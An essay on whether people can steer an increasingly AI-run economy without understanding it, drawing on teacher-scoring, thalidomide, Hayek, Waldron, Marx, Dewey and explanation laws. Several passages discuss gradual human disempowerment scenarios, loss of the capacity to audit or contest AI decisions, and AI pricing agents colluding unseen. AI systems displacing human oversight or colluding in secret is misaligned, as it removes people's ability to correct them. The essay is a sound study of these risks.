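A worker whose employer offered her the lowest wage she would accept could still quit once she learned that her colleagues earned more, even if she didn't know how the employer had worked out the offer. People often look after their interests this way, by judging what they get from an economy and reacting when they don't like it. If that is enough, they can protect themselves in an economy they don't understand.

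### Control by results

People can steer an economy without understanding much about how it works. Shoppers stop buying bread that goes mouldy, whatever they know about baking. Voters throw out governments after a recession, though few could say what caused it. A regulator can limit how much sulphur a power station emits and let its engineers decide how to comply. The same is true of boycotts, strikes, donations and a preference for jobs in certain industries, which Kulveit and colleagues list among the ways people deliberately steer an economy.

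We can call this control by results. It needs

- a measure of the results that people can trust,
- the power to act on what the measure shows, and
- enough time to reverse a mistake before the damage becomes permanent.

Understanding isn't on the list, but some of these things may depend on it.

#### A measure people can trust

Good teaching is hard to recognise, as Washington, D.C., found when it tried to control its schools by results. In 2009, when only 8 per cent of eighth graders were performing at grade level in mathematics, the city introduced IMPACT, a system that used a statistical model to identify poor teachers. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) reports that the model was complex and proprietary, and that teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure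 it couldn't explain.

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil describes what may have gone wrong for another teacher, Sarah Wysocki, in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). Parents and her principal thought highly of Wysocki, but the model gave her a low score and the city fired her. The model scored teachers by comparing their pupils' test results with what earlier results predicted. Wysocki had noticed that some pupils who arrived with good reading scores could barely read, and she suspected that someone at their previous school had corrected their answer sheets. If a pupil's real level was 40, the false score was 60, and Wysocki brought the pupil up to 50, the pupil's recorded score would fall by 10 points even though their reading had improved by 10.

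Nobody proved that this explained her score. But people who looked only at the scores had no reason to doubt them, so it took someone who knew the pupils to suspect the measure. A defender of control by results could reply that the city should have used several measures and investigated disagreements, such as the one between Wysocki's score and her principal's opinion. That would have helped, but the principal's opinion was useful because he understood teaching.

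A whole economy could have the same problem. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which output grows quickly and people stay fairly rich, while more and more economic activity serves AI operations instead of human wants. People who looked only at the growth rate would miss the problem, because they would need to know what the growth consisted of. Statisticians could probably tell them that without understanding any particular firm's decisions, so a coarse understanding of the whole economy would be enough to see this problem.

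#### The power to act

Power depends much less on understanding. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, strikes lose their force when firms can hire AI workers, and boycotts lose theirs when people have a smaller share of the money. This would be true even if everybody understood the economy perfectly. The café manager similarly lost her bargaining power when headquarters no longer needed her.

But people can lose the power to act by losing a skill. A firm can switch off a bad purchasing system only if somebody can do the purchasing without it. Its customers gain little by leaving if its rivals use the same system.

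#### Time to reverse a mistake

Understanding a system's choices is most useful when their results come slowly. Suppose the coffee exporter's system makes 1,000 purchases a day, and 2 per cent of them are of beans that will go stale in the warehouse. If complaints take 90 days to arrive, it will have made 1,800 bad purchases by then. A buyer who could see what was wrong with the choices on the first day might stop after 20 bad purchases.

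People can manage without understanding an economy when results come fast and they can undo the damage. During the Flash Crash of 2010, one exchange's five-second trading pause helped stop the fall in prices before anyone knew the cause, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Investors in those trades got their money back without waiting for regulators to explain the crash, which took months.

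### The official who refuses

Some damage is permanent. In September 1960 the American drug company Merrell applied to the Food and Drug Administration to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. Under the law at the time, the company could sell the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was poor, and for over a year she kept asking for more while the company complained to her superiors. After reading a report that the drug could damage patients' nerves, she also asked whether it might harm a foetus.

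In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and in March 1962 Merrell withdrew its application. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States.

People in West Germany eventually controlled the drug by its results, when doctors noticed the injuries and the manufacturer withdrew it four years after it went on sale. Kelsey didn't know that thalidomide caused birth defects, or how it worked, which scientists didn't work out for decades. But she understood enough about drug trials to see that the company hadn't shown what it claimed to have shown. This knowledge of her own part of the system let her act before there were any results to judge.

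She could stop the drug because she saw a fault and because the company needed her agency's consent. A retired drug reviewer might see what is wrong with an application but be unable to do anything about it. If an agency had an AI system both read the evidence and make the decision, its staff would lose the ability to find faults and the power to act on them.

The system might do the job better, since it could read every page of every application and notice errors that a tired reviewer would miss. It could also refuse, as many language models already refuse some requests. But whoever controls the system could change what it refuses, whereas Merrell could only try to persuade Kelsey or get her superiors to overrule her.

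Her superiors backed her, and many other officials have gone along with decisions they knew were wrong, so we shouldn't rely too much on refusals. Still, governments have had to take them into account. Kulveit and colleagues note that even autocratic rulers need some popular support or acquiescence, since states depend on their citizens for labour, taxes and soldiers. This is part of what they mean by implicit alignment. Soldiers can refuse an order without understanding the economy, but they have to understand what it requires them to do.

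### Whether people would push back

People can also refuse in large numbers. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for neglecting this. He objects that in Kulveit and colleagues' account, every feedback loop worsens people's loss of influence, so people look on while society slides towards disaster.

Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could redirect or reverse the slide. The way people interpret what is happening to them can produce political movements. People may also resist when they feel someone is taking away their freedom. Countries with different laws and histories will adopt AI in different ways and at different speeds. His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters, who recently used collective bargaining and strikes to win rules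 on AI.

He calls the most dramatic possibility a "social singularity". This would happen if people's expectation of very advanced AI caused a reaction strong enough to change how AI developed, perhaps even preventing what they expected. A bank run is similar, except that the expectation comes true. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does.

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the problem and stop it, and answer "not necessarily", because companies that profit from replacing people have political influence. Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment. So the two sides disagree about how strong the resistance would be, and neither has a way to measure it.

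Losing distributed understanding wouldn't necessarily stop people from resisting. Jedlička observes that when firms lay off staff, whom the public blames matters more than whether AI was really the cause. Not understanding the economy might even make people angrier, but it could also make them more likely to attack the wrong thing. In Nottinghamshire, Luddites often broke only the stocking frames of employers who cut pay rates or made shoddy goods, which they could do because they knew the trade. That knowledge wasn't enough for them to win, since the government sent troops and made frame-breaking punishable by death.

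*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) gives lost understanding a much larger role. It starts from institutions that bypass human deliberation because they see it as slow and expensive. Each time they bypass it, their staff get less practice and some of the experts leave. Eventually nobody can audit or contest the AI systems' decisions, and rebuilding that ability would mean spending money on people who do the job worse than the systems. In Sahoo's simulation, the ability to govern falls below the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Giving people formal ways to contest decisions and guaranteeing some attention to important problems only delays this to between 25 and 35 years.

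These figures come from equations he chose, not from observation, so they show only that the process he describes is possible. He also assumes that institutions won't pay to keep skills they rarely use, but regulators make airlines do so. Pilots regularly practise in simulators for engine failures that most will never face.

Sahoo's mechanism answers part of Jedlička's criticism by explaining why resistance might fail or come too late. But it does not explain why people lose influence in the first place. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, this happens mainly because others stop needing their work.

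### Hayek on submitting to the market

Even if people can't easily correct an economy, they might have good reasons to accept it. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) noticed that people were growing less willing to submit to any rule or necessity whose reasons they didn't understand. He thought this attitude was often commendable, but that nobody could fully satisfy it in economic life. A worker may have to change jobs because of more circumstances than any one mind could grasp. A central planner couldn't give him an adequate explanation either, because it would involve the whole plan, which only a few people could follow.

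Hayek thought that people who reject the market because they can't understand it have only one alternative, "an equally uncontrollable and therefore arbitrary power of other men". When a new machine or a foreign rival lowers the price of cloth, a weaver may lose his living without anyone having decided that he should, whereas in a planned economy somebody would have made that decision.

This choice is too stark. Most modern economies combine markets with unions, safety laws and deposit insurance, which let people correct particular outcomes without planning the whole economy. Hayek himself allows for some of this, and a few pages later he supports a guaranteed minimum for everyone.

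His defence could also apply to an economy of AI agents if no one controlled the outcome. If thousands of firms used different agents and none could influence the price of batteries, a supplier who lost business would be in much the same position as the weaver. But if all the sellers rented their pricing system from one company, that company could raise every price overnight. Customers would still see only a price, but people at the company could have chosen a different one. By Hayek's reasoning, the customers would be subject to the arbitrary power of others, and they would find this hard to discover if nobody outside the company understood the system.

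### An order that can explain itself

The legal philosopher Waldron (1987), in *Theoretical Foundations of Liberalism*, takes the demand for reasons more seriously than Hayek does. He traces it to the Enlightenment, when thinkers grew confident that people could understand both nature and society, and lost patience with authority that rested on tradition or mystery. Waldron argues that liberals must be able, in principle, to justify a social order to every person who lives under it. If they can't justify it to someone, it should give way to other arrangements as far as that person is concerned.

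Waldron mainly asks what makes it legitimate to enforce a social order on people. He doesn't require everyone to have actually agreed to it, which has hardly ever happened. Some liberals ask instead whether people would agree, as a surgeon might ask whether an unconscious patient would consent. Immanuel Kant set a weaker standard. He thought a law could be just if it was merely possible for a whole people to agree to it.

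Hayek and Waldron may disagree less than they seem to, because they may be talking about different things. Waldron compares the main features of a good society to the charter of a club whose members founded it. Members can understand and accept a charter without understanding everything that happens in the club. In the same way, someone could accept a market after learning how prices spread news of a tin shortage, and then put up with a particular price that nobody can explain to her. Hayek was asking people to accept particular prices, and much of his book tries to justify the market system itself.

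This reconciliation works only if the general explanation is true. If AI sellers learn to keep prices high without competing, it is false to tell a customer that a high price reflects scarcity. If nobody can find out whether they are doing this, nobody can justify the arrangement to her. She doesn't need to understand the sellers' systems, but someone needs to be able to check whether the sellers are competing.

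#### What an explanation lets people do

Vredenburgh (2022) explains why reasons matter to the person who gets them. She starts with Josef K., the character in Franz Kafka's *The Trial* whom the authorities arrest and finally execute without telling him the charge. He can't appeal effectively, and he couldn't have avoided punishment by obeying rules that he didn't know. He lacks what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which includes the abilities to

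- tell decision-makers about one's interests and values, for example when they write the rules,
- plan ahead in the light of the rules, as a student does who works towards the qualifications for a job, and
- hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness.

Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to the explanations they need for this. In her view, something is a right if it protects an important interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives would, and isn't too burdensome. The explanations would give the rules behind a decision and the reasons for those rules, and experts would help people understand the explanations free of charge. She limits the right to hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, such as courts, large employers and lenders.

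Nobody runs a market as a whole, so nobody owes the weaver an explanation of the price of cloth. But Vredenburgh's argument would apply to more of the economy if decisions moved from markets into large organisations, as they might if the owners of a chain could run every café from headquarters. If headquarters dismissed a manager because of a score, the manager would have someone to ask for a reason, unlike a café owner who loses customers to a rival.

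In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher discusses government by "algocracy", his word for systems in which algorithms structure how people make decisions and limit what they can do. He argues that legitimate public decisions need both good outcomes and a procedure that people can take part in and follow. Algorithms may improve the outcomes while making the procedure impossible to follow. Danaher doubts that people can or should just resist such systems, since they would lose real benefits. He is also pessimistic about adapting by, for example, enhancing human abilities or giving individuals their own algorithms. If he is right, controlling such a system by its results can't make it legitimate, however well it works.

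#### Law and bureaucracy are opaque too

One objection is that hardly anyone understands the tax code, and that government offices made baffling decisions long before computers. Vredenburgh accepts this. She says that bureaucracies can be opaque in much the same way as algorithms, so she applies her argument to both.

The comparison shows that algorithms aren't the only opaque authorities, but that isn't a reason to accept any of them. It also leaves out whether people can get an explanation when they need one. A taxpayer who can't follow the tax code can hire an accountant, who can usually point to the rule that applies. The teachers in Washington found nobody who could explain their scores. Part of their trouble was the company's secrecy, which a law could end, but a law couldn't make a neural network readable.

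Other philosophers doubt that people have the right Vredenburgh defends. *No right to an explanation*, a recent article, denies it for most cases and most kinds of explanation, including explanations of particular bureaucratic decisions. One reason is that other remedies might do more good. If a bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, they may prefer a new assessment by an independent lender to an explanation of the refusal. A new assessment would correct the mistake, but if the bank was right to refuse, it wouldn't tell the applicant what to change before applying again.

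### Why "not new" may be no comfort

Hayek's followers take comfort from the fact that markets have always been beyond people's understanding, but other writers have thought it terrible. In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx describes producers who work separately and find out only when they exchange their goods whether anyone needed their work. The values of the goods keep changing, whatever the producers want or expect. The producers see their own social relations as relations between things, and these things "rule the producers instead of being ruled by them". For example, after the power loom arrived, English hand-loom weavers took as long as before to weave their cloth, but what they made in an hour was worth half as much.

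Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. Marx would have answered that under capitalism they never were, and that this needed to change. The Hayekian reply is that people prospered, so not understanding the economy did them no harm. For Marx, a prosperous weaver would still have lost something, because the market, not the weavers, determined what became of their work. On this view, the harm predates AI but still needs correcting, and AI may add to it.

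However, people who value distributed understanding cannot easily rely on Marx. The weavers understood their own work well, and it didn't save them. His remedy was for freely associated producers to regulate production according to a plan, and Hayek's arguments about knowledge are strong objections to that. One can accept Marx's complaint without his remedy, but then it isn't clear what would resolve it.

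In the 1920s the American journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey argued about what people could do in a society too complex for them. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), Lippmann compared the private citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row, who can't follow the play and struggles to stay awake. He thought it pointless to expect the public to understand policy. He recommended control by results, in which the public supports the people in office when things go well and their opponents when things go badly, because he thought the public could do no more than that.

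In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), Dewey agreed with much of this description. He thought modern industry affected people in such indirect and far-reaching ways that they often couldn't trace the effects or recognise that they shared a problem. But he didn't want to leave government to experts, who he thought would lose touch with the people they served. The person who wears a shoe, he wrote, "knows best that it pinches and where it pinches", even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it.

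Dewey's comparison makes control by results look more demanding than Lippmann suggested. The wearer doesn't have to know how to make shoes, but somebody has to listen to her and know how to mend them. If customers complained about an AI-run firm's purchasing system, the firm could install a different one without learning what was wrong with the first, much as someone might throw away painful shoes and buy another pair. That works as long as a better system is available and customers can tell which system caused the problem.

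### Laws that already require understanding

Governments already insist on some understanding in parts of the economy. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender turns them down. Under the regulation that implements it, a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. But the reasons can be very thin. According to the official commentary, a lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short.

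A computer can also produce such reasons without anyone understanding the decision. One method that the commentary accepts is to compare the applicant with people who only just qualified. Suppose they typically get 30 points for income and 20 for length of residence, and the applicant gets 10 and 18. Income is then the main reason she was turned down, because she falls 20 points short on income and only 2 on residence. This method accurately explains a scoring system that adds up points, but it may not accurately explain an AI system in which income matters only in combination with something else.

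The European Union's data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers have disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit assessor had actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A technician can find that out by running the system again with different data.

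These rules apply when a lender refuses someone or when a person asks. An EU regulation on algorithmic trading, in force since January 2018, instead requires people to understand the systems in advance. Investment firms must employ enough staff who know their trading algorithms and strategies. Their compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the law, must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work and stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details.

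The regulation also requires control by results. Staff must monitor trading as it happens, with automatic alerts within five seconds, and the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. So EU lawmakers didn't think firms could rely on an off switch alone. But "a general understanding" of an algorithm is much less than the ability to explain each trade. Staff at one firm also don't have to know anything about the algorithms at another, so the regulation supports coverage within each firm but does little for overlap between them.
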